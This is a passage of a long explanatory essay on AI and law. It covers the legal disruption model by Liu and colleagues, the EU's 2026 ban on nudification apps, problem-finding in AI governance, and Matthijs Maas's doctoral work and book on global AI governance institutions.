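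The responses also affect one another. Drones may at the same time need new liability rules (development), help the police watch people (displacement) and help gangs smuggle drugs (destruction). If lawmakers amend each area of law separately, the changes may conflict and leave the legal system less able to handle later disruption. Displacement can also lead to development, as when wiretapping and DNA tests changed police work and then prompted new laws.

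Lawmakers may also do nothing. This is harmless if the disruption was imaginary. As the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has pointed out, nobody asks whether traffic rules still apply to cars with electric windows. If the disruption is real, Liu and his co-authors expect inaction to cause further disruptive moments or erosion.

### Deepfakes and the EU ban on "nudification" apps

The authors discuss deepfakes in several passages that together illustrate nearly the whole model. The first barrier fell when convincing forgeries became technically possible. The second fell when people recognised uses for them, such as pornography and political deception. People also recognised that a politician caught on a genuine recording can say it is fake. This less obvious use requires no further invention, or even an actual deepfake, as long as the public knows that deepfakes exist. The third barrier falls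 whenever people who were already able to forge sexual images of someone they know stop regarding it as off limits.

Legislators may need to extend a privacy law that does not cover incriminating fakes, and courts may need new rules of evidence if checking every recording becomes too expensive. Both changes are legal development. Governments that relied on automatic detection to block fakes would be moving towards displacement. Unenforceable bans would mean erosion, and if the public stopped believing any recording, including official ones, that would be a step towards decline.

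The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude or sexual images of real people, shows how regulation has changed since 2019. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The article appeared six years earlier, so the comparison that follows applies its model but does not come from the article itself.

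Euronews (2026) reported that before the ban, EU law treated such images mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law specifically prohibited them. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the legislation, told the outlet that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty". In the model's terms, this was a gap combined with uncertainty, and the EU responded with legal development by adding prohibitions to its existing AI Act. Once the process began, the EU moved quickly from the Council's negotiating position on 13 March 2026 to final adoption on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026).

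The ban's subject is as narrow as those of the 2019 bans, but it regulates more of the technology. The text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, along with child sexual abuse material. It does not cover political deception or fake text. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the provisional deal covered systems sold without reasonable safety measures as well as those built to produce such material. A company with a general image generator therefore has to prevent people from using it this way, for instance through the safe prompt design or abuse detection mentioned in Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

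Alongside the ban, the EU has broader rules. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). This combination addresses much of the Copenhagen criticism, but it also suggests that the criticism went too far, because some harms need their own rule. A fake nude humiliates the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake, so a label doesn't prevent the harm in the way it may stop a fake speech from deceiving voters.

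Enforcement is less encouraging. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten leading sites still online on the ban's first day. The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The tenth site, which had apparently gone offline, was subject to Estonian law. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher, but fines do little to deter website operators whom regulators cannot reach.

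It is still too early to call this destruction, a term Liu and colleagues reserve for sustained failure. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools, an approach that may work better than pursuing each site. The term will fit if the sites are still thriving after a year or two of such efforts.

### Whether existing law can adapt, and what the model cannot do

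Some lawyers doubt that AI disrupts the law enough to need a model like this. Legal systems have adapted gradually to many technologies, and courts can often stretch old rules to cover new cases. Hopster and Maas cite Kristen Eichensehr, who argues that when states debate whether existing international law covers a new technology, several factors often settle the debate in favour of the existing rules.

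Liu and colleagues reply that this view overlooks indirect effects. A lawyer who only asks whether a rule fits a new machine will not notice that AI has changed the conditions the rule relies on. The right to work, for example, depends on economies continuing to need most people's labour, and mass unemployment would undermine it even if every law about AI itself were clear. In a note, Liu and colleagues connect this to the boring-apocalypses framework by treating AI as a hazard whose effect depends on weaknesses already in the law.

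This is a good reason to look beyond individual rules, but it doesn't show that gradual adaptation will fail. Industrialisation also had enormous indirect effects, and legislatures eventually responded with factory and labour laws. The disagreement is about whether law can adapt as fast as AI changes. The paper ends with an image of AI on an exponential curve overtaking law's straight line, but it presents this only as a conditional and measures neither.

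Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not explain what makes development, displacement or destruction more likely in a given case, and that spotting a disruptive moment in real time would require more detail. The word "moment" is also an idealisation, since pressure on the law may build up for years before anyone notices.

The threshold for disruption also depends on who applies the model. Someone using it descriptively counts as disruptive only what a legal system has already recognised as beyond its existing rules. This avoids second-guessing the legal system, but the recognition comes too late to prevent harm. Someone using it predictively argues that a technology *ought* to count as disruptive, perhaps because it frustrates regulators' stated goals, threatens the basic conditions of human agency or violates some other moral or political principle. The model does not specify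 which of these grounds to use, so two analysts could disagree about whether a disruptive moment had occurred and have no way to settle it within the model.

Another problem is that the model fits almost any outcome. A new statute counts as development, a failed one as erosion, and inaction as a return to the default. No result of the EU ban could prove the model wrong, so describing the ban successfully is weak evidence for it. The model is useful for the questions it prompts. A legislator who had used it in 2019 might have asked about fake text, courtroom evidence and enforcement before settling on a narrow ban.

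### Problem-finding

In *Solving for X?*, Liu and Maas (2021) turn this kind of questioning into a general approach to AI governance. They observe that most strategies address clear, separate clusters of problems defined in advance. They consider this problem-solving necessary but insufficient, and want to complement it with problem-finding.

Their framework has four levels. Level 0 ("business as usual") and level 1 ("governance puzzle-solving") involve problem-solving, while level 2 ("governance disruptor-finding") and level 3 ("charting macrostrategic trajectories") involve problem-finding. Deepfakes, which are not Liu and Maas's own example, can illustrate the difference. At level 0, a prosecutor applies existing harassment law to a fake nude. At level 1, a legislature notices that the law misses some cases and drafts a ban. At level 2, a researcher asks what happens to trials when courts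 can no longer rely on recordings. At level 3, a researcher asks what kind of public life a society wants once anyone can fabricate evidence.

The recommendation for long-term governance is to work at both the higher and lower levels, but it is hard to decide how much effort each deserves. Victims of fake nudes need the level 1 answer now, while a search for undiscovered problems has no obvious end and may turn up many that never materialise.

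### Later work and reception

In an announcement on downes.ca, one of the co-authors suggested that, because law is a system of norms, the legal disruption model might help explain how technology disrupts any such system. Hopster and Maas have since taken up the connection with ethics. They distinguish first-order problems, which existing norms can handle, from second-order disruptions, which call the norms themselves into question. How to apply the rules of warfare to an autonomous weapon is a first-order problem. It becomes a second-order disruption if nobody can be responsible for what the weapon does, because the rules may then no longer make sense.

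Hopster and Maas argue that scholars should study technology, values and law together, because each changes the others. For example, digital technology had put pressure on the idea of privacy as secrecy, which might have led people to stop valuing privacy. They argue that the EU's 2016 data protection law, the GDPR, instead helped redirect the change, so that privacy came to mean something closer to the appropriate flow of information. Changes in values can also affect the law. If generative AI makes artistic skill widely available, people may value creativity differently, and that could reopen the question of what copyright should protect.

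This partly explains how social values change in response to technology, which the 2020 model had left open. But the GDPR case is only a sketch, and Hopster and Maas present their cases as indicative and incomplete. Showing that the law changed people's idea of privacy would take evidence of what Europeans thought before and after it, ideally compared with people elsewhere.

The 2020 article appears to have been cited more than the boring-apocalypses paper. A copy of the article's University of Copenhagen research page from 30 April 2026 showed 45 Scopus citations and 459 downloads. The citation count does not distinguish researchers who applied the model from those who mentioned it in passing. According to the university's page on AI-LeD, the group applied part of the model to criminal justice in an article for a UN crime research institute's collection on AI. Jeroen Hopster of Utrecht University,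 who was from outside the group, worked with both legal disruption and problem-finding, but he did so with Maas, who had helped to develop them.

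## Matthijs Maas's doctorate and his work on global AI governance

Matthijs Maas helped write both of the Copenhagen frameworks, but his interest in catastrophic risk began before he met Liu. In an interview with CSER, he traces it to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, which he read around 2013 as a master's student in Edinburgh. Sagan describes near misses in Cold War nuclear forces, several of which avoided escalation only by luck. Maas concluded that even highly skilled operators may be unable to make accidents rare enough when the stakes are extreme.

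In 2014, while working at a Dutch think tank, Maas attended a workshop by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, who introduced him to a broader range of extreme risks. He later assisted researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and joined a network on the global politics of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. While working on that network's research agenda, he came to see AI as a general-purpose technology, with uses in almost every field, that could easily add to extreme risks.

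Maas met Liu in 2016 at CSER's first conference on catastrophic risk, where the boring-apocalypses paper also began. He gave a student presentation on what nuclear non-proliferation could teach about AI arms control. He says his conversations with Liu there led him to pursue a doctorate on AI governance, and his University of Copenhagen profile lists Liu as the supervisor. He also wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* with colleagues in The Hague (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017), which considered what AI would mean for small and medium-sized armed forces.

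Liu therefore seems to have drawn Maas into academic law, not into AI or existential risk. Maas credits the Copenhagen faculty with letting him explore a wider range of concepts for thinking about technological risk and the disruption of international law. He also warns that any account of his route is one he has pieced together afterwards, and that it leaves out much of the chance involved.

### The article that the group built on

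The group also drew on Maas's ideas. In August 2019, while still a doctoral fellow, he published *International Law Does Not Compute*. He argued that technology changes legal situations directly, by creating new entities or behaviour, and indirectly, by shifting incentives or values. He divided AI's possible effects on international law into development, displacement and destruction, which he also called patching, substitution and erosion.

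Maas thought international law could in principle develop to accommodate many of the challenges posed by AI. He saw little prospect of an automated international law, although AI might help to enforce compliance. But he expected AI in practice to be destructive to key areas of international law. He thought the gaps in the law would be hard to patch, and that AI would give powerful states strategic capabilities that weakened their reasons to take part in legal regimes or comply with them.

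This pessimism is more justified for international law than for domestic law. A parliament can restrict a company without its consent, but a treaty generally binds only the states that join it, and the states with the most advanced AI may have the least reason to join. Still, states sometimes agree to limit weapons they value highly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Maas identified a real obstacle, but it doesn't by itself show that AI *will* prove destructive.

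In a note to the University of Copenhagen group's 2020 article, Liu and his co-authors say that their three pathways follow and expand Maas's categories. They also took from him the four forms of legal development, which he had adapted from Lyria Bennett Moses for international law. One of his examples of obsolescence is that rules on prisoners of war could lose their purpose if machines largely replaced human soldiers. The group extended the scheme to law in general and added an account of how a disruptive moment arises.

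Publication dates don't show who first had each idea. Maas belonged to AI-LeD and was Liu's student when he wrote the 2019 article, so the two could have discussed the categories long before either published them. John Danaher, another 2020 co-author, interviewed Maas about this work for a podcast. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Podcast interview*, they discussed legal uncertainty, obsolescence, automated enforcement and whether AI could drive states away from multilateral cooperation.

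### From killer robots to military networks

Liu and Maas also worked on military AI with Léonard Van Rompaey. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, the editorial for an issue of the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*, Liu, Van Rompaey and Maas (2019) asked whether networked AI systems were disrupting the battlefield. Each of them also contributed an article to the issue (*New Issue*, 2019). Liu argued for a move from autonomy towards "networks and systems approaches", and Van Rompaey for a shift from autonomous weapons to military networks.

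In a hypothetical targeting system, a drone sends images to analysis software, which recommends a target. An officer approves the recommendation, and a second drone fires. A rule requiring human approval before a weapon fires would allow this strike, even though the officer may have had only seconds to check a recommendation based on data that no person had examined. The danger comes from the connections between the machines and the people, as in Liu's argument about fleets of identical cars.

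Maas had reached a similar view through nuclear accidents. Organisational researchers use "normal accidents" for failures that arise from the ordinary working of complex systems, without any single gross error. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas drew on this idea for lessons about deploying AI responsibly. His thinking and Liu's were probably closest here before they began to publish together, since both looked for the source of harm in the system.

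In his contribution to the journal issue, *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI* (2019), Maas examined how to write rules that survive technical change. Most of the international debate concerned lethal autonomous weapons and how to preserve "meaningful human control" over them. Maas warned that new technology could bypass such narrow rules directly, if a new capability did not fit the existing legal categories, or indirectly, by changing the risks of military AI or the incentives and values of the states developing it. He compared three approaches to the problem but offered no definitive blueprint.

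One option is to stretch old rules by analogy, but this soon reaches its limits. In *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a talk about institutional design, Maas (2024) gave the example of the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, which dealt with bombardment from balloons. A lawyer who used them to ban weapons in orbit would probably fail what he called the "laugh test". The basic principles of the law of war are general enough to apply to any weapon, but states can disagree about what they require of a particular piece of software.

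### The dissertation and its three lenses

Maas first planned a thesis of separate papers, called "Towards a Global Governance Regime for Artificial Intelligence", with a particular interest in security. He submitted the final thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, in September 2020 and presented it in April 2021. In a later post introducing it, *‘Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change’ (PhD dissertation)*, he says it explores how to govern a changing technology, in a changing world, with governance systems that may themselves change. He studies each kind of change through its own lens: sociotechnical change, governance disruption and regime complexity. The hypothetical targeting system, which is not an example from the thesis, helps show what each lens adds.

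Sociotechnical change is change in what people can do, and in how they act, as a technology comes into use. Maas expects continual changes in AI's capabilities and uses to put pressure on existing treaties and leave states unsure when and why they need new ones. A regulator taking this approach would start with conduct, such as the way officers using the targeting system approve strikes faster and with less information than before. They would still do so if the army switched to a different algorithm, so a rule about a particular kind of algorithm would not address the change in their conduct.

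The next step is to ask what type of problem the new conduct creates. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas’ Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) lists Maas's six "problem logics" as ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes, common benefits and governance disruption. If the software mistakes civilians for soldiers, the army has a safety problem that better testing may reduce. If rival armies speed up their decisions because each fears being slower, the problem is structural. Testing could even make that problem worse by giving commanders more confidence in fast decisions, and only an agreement between the rivals is likely to help.

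Governance disruption concerns AI's effects on international law itself. States may use AI to help make, monitor and enforce treaties and settle disputes, or to contest any of this. For the targeting system, inspectors might use AI to compare strike records with satellite images and detect treaty breaches. States could then accept an agreement they would otherwise reject as impossible to check. But satellite images reveal little about compliance with a limit on software, and a government could change the code after an inspection.

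Maas (2021), in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*, developed this part of the thesis further. He described three ways automation could displace ordinary international law. Machines could help create rules and arbitrate disputes, they could monitor and enforce the rules, or states could replace legal rules with technical designs that control behaviour. He then listed ten roles for AI, some with opposite effects. It could reduce or even end the fragmentation of international law into separate regimes, or it could speed that fragmentation up. The list helps in thinking through possibilities, but a government would still need to know which role is likely.

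Regime complexity means that several overlapping institutions govern one issue without a single authority above them. Maas argues that changes in global governance affect whether states can agree on a comprehensive treaty or must rely on a patchwork of informal institutions. For the targeting system, a UN weapons convention might address the weapon, the general law of war would govern the strike, and two rivals might agree separately on measures to avoid accidental escalation. Each covers part of the problem, and a state that dislikes the rules in one forum can try another.

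In a 2024 talk, Maas said the campaign against killer robots began in 2009 and moved into the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014. By 2023, states had produced mostly non-binding guidelines and political declarations.

Maas sees both advantages and drawbacks in a single strong organisation. It would have more political authority than a dozen separate forums, and governments could take part in it more easily. But it could be slow and brittle, and it might have to weaken its rules until every member could accept them. With separate forums, states can shop for the one that suits them, which can obstruct good policy but can also help them get round an obstructive body. Maas concludes that much depends on how an institution is designed.

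The thesis ends with a procedure for studying any actual or proposed AI regime. An analyst examines the regime's origins, how its institutions fit together, how it is changing and what effects its organisation has, then looks for ways to keep it effective, resilient and coherent. For the targeting system, the analyst would check whether the UN convention, the law of war and the rivals' own agreement support one another before proposing a fourth set of rules.

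About two years after submitting the thesis, Maas judged that most of its analysis had held up "very well, fairly well, or functionally well". He was most confident about the claims specific to AI governance, and he invited readers to point out claims that had failed. He said he might refine a number of conclusions but did not name them, and his overall assessment is too general to test.

Later evidence seems to support the emphasis on regime complexity. In 2024 Maas counted more than 160 sets of AI ethics principles, along with initiatives by the OECD, the G7, the UN and industry, many of them non-binding. Europe was also moving towards binding rules through the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention, so fragmentation did not rule out hard law.

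### From Copenhagen to LawAI

Maas joined CSER in October 2020. According to his CSER profile, he worked there on how military AI could contribute to global catastrophic risk, how AI affects international law, and when states have held back from developing a technology. He also worked on what he called "Plan-B" governance. He wanted to know what states could do in the meantime if they cannot agree on comprehensive rules for high-risk AI, and how to stop new technology from bypassing the rules if they do agree. The second question continues his work on innovation-proof rules almost unchanged.

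He applied the first lens in "Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change", a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. After CSER he became head of AI research at the Legal Priorities Project, and is now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). According to LawAI, his recent publications include *Treaty-Following AI* (December 2025), whose title suggests that he still sees a role for AI in making international law work.

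His work has also become more practical. In the 2024 talk, he presented seven models for an international AI institution, based on a review he wrote with José Jaime Villalobos. One resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and would build scientific consensus. Another follows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and would enforce restrictions on dangerous technology. Maas said that inspectors could not safeguard AI the way they safeguard nuclear material, and that the necessary oversight would be very intrusive.

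He also explained why governments often prefer existing institutions. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took about a decade to assume a leading role in non-proliferation and gained much stronger verification powers only in 1997. A similar delay could be serious for AI. Acting early is also difficult, because people cannot easily predict a technology's effects until many are using it, and by then it is hard to control. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Maas argued that the choice of initial structure matters because states may find it difficult to change later.

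### The book

Oxford University Press published Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* in September 2025. He had described it three years earlier as a rewriting of his thesis. The book keeps the main structure of the thesis, including the three lenses, the six problem logics, the division into development, displacement and destruction, and a five-step procedure for analysing AI regimes.

The changes reflect how much AI governance had grown. In the thesis, the third kind of change was a shift in global governance generally. LawAI's *OUP Book* describes it as political change in "the global AI regime complex", a system of AI institutions that had barely begun to form when Maas started his doctorate. The book also covers the race to build general-purpose AI since 2022 and the ambitions of countries such as the United Arab Emirates, France and South Korea. Maas now puts more weight on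 human choice, arguing that AI's path depends on the institutions people build.

The book's contents clearly draw on Maas's work in Copenhagen, where he wrote his 2019 article and refined its three categories with Liu and others. Leiden University's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2026), an announcement of a book talk, mentions his Copenhagen doctorate but not Liu. LawAI's description and Rayón-Viña's review do not mention Liu either. Short descriptions of a book seldom name its author's supervisor, so these omissions are weak evidence of how much Maas thinks he owes Liu.

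Rayón-Viña thinks the most interesting part of the first lens is its question about what kind of problem a regulator faces, which she prefers to another list of general principles. She also praises Maas for connecting social, legal and institutional change without assuming that technology determines the outcome or that law is a complete answer. She is less happy with the book's length, because the early chapters mostly explain the background and the argument begins only in chapter 4, as if Maas had joined two different projects.

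Her more important criticism is about power. She thinks many public administrations lack the staff to do this kind of analysis, and Maas says little about who would pay for experts to help them. He also doesn't explain in detail why those who profit from secrecy or rapid change would accept limits. Sipowo had made a similar complaint about Liu's first book.

The complaint is only partly fair to Maas, who does recognise the conflict of interests. Since 2019 he has argued that AI reduces the incentive for powerful states to follow international law. But if Rayón-Viña is right, he offers no convincing way to change those incentives. A government can follow all five steps, identify the best institution and still find that the leading AI powers refuse to join.

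### How Liu and Maas differ

Liu mostly uses AI to expose faults in the law. Maas shares the Copenhagen group's suspicion of rules tied to particular machines, but he spends more time on which institutions states should build. The possible goals he listed in 2024 included safety tests before release, limits on the computing power used to train AI models, and bans on dangerous capabilities. Some of these regulate the technology quite directly.

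A limit on computing power shows the tension. It may become outdated as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing, a weakness the Copenhagen work would lead one to expect, but it gives inspectors something they can measure now. Someone who believes extreme danger may be close has good reason to accept an imperfect rule and revise it later.

Maas and Liu also differ in emphasis on existential risk. Maas co-wrote the boring-apocalypses paper, so he is unlikely to reject Liu's doubts about single catastrophic events, but extreme risk from AI is a central concern of his research. In the CSER interview he said that even existing machine learning could produce a global catastrophe if someone integrated it unsafely into nuclear command and control. This example combines the two approaches, since the AI could be ordinary and the disaster would come from connecting it to a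 dangerous and fragile system.

One of Maas's institutional models is a body that would respond to AI emergencies, limit the damage and reduce continuing vulnerabilities, much as the boring-apocalypses framework might recommend. He considers it inadequate for advanced AI because it would respond to risks after they arose instead of preventing them. He is right to put prevention first if a single AI failure could be irreversible, but this body could be one of the most valuable institutions on his list if the greater danger is a long series of smaller failures.
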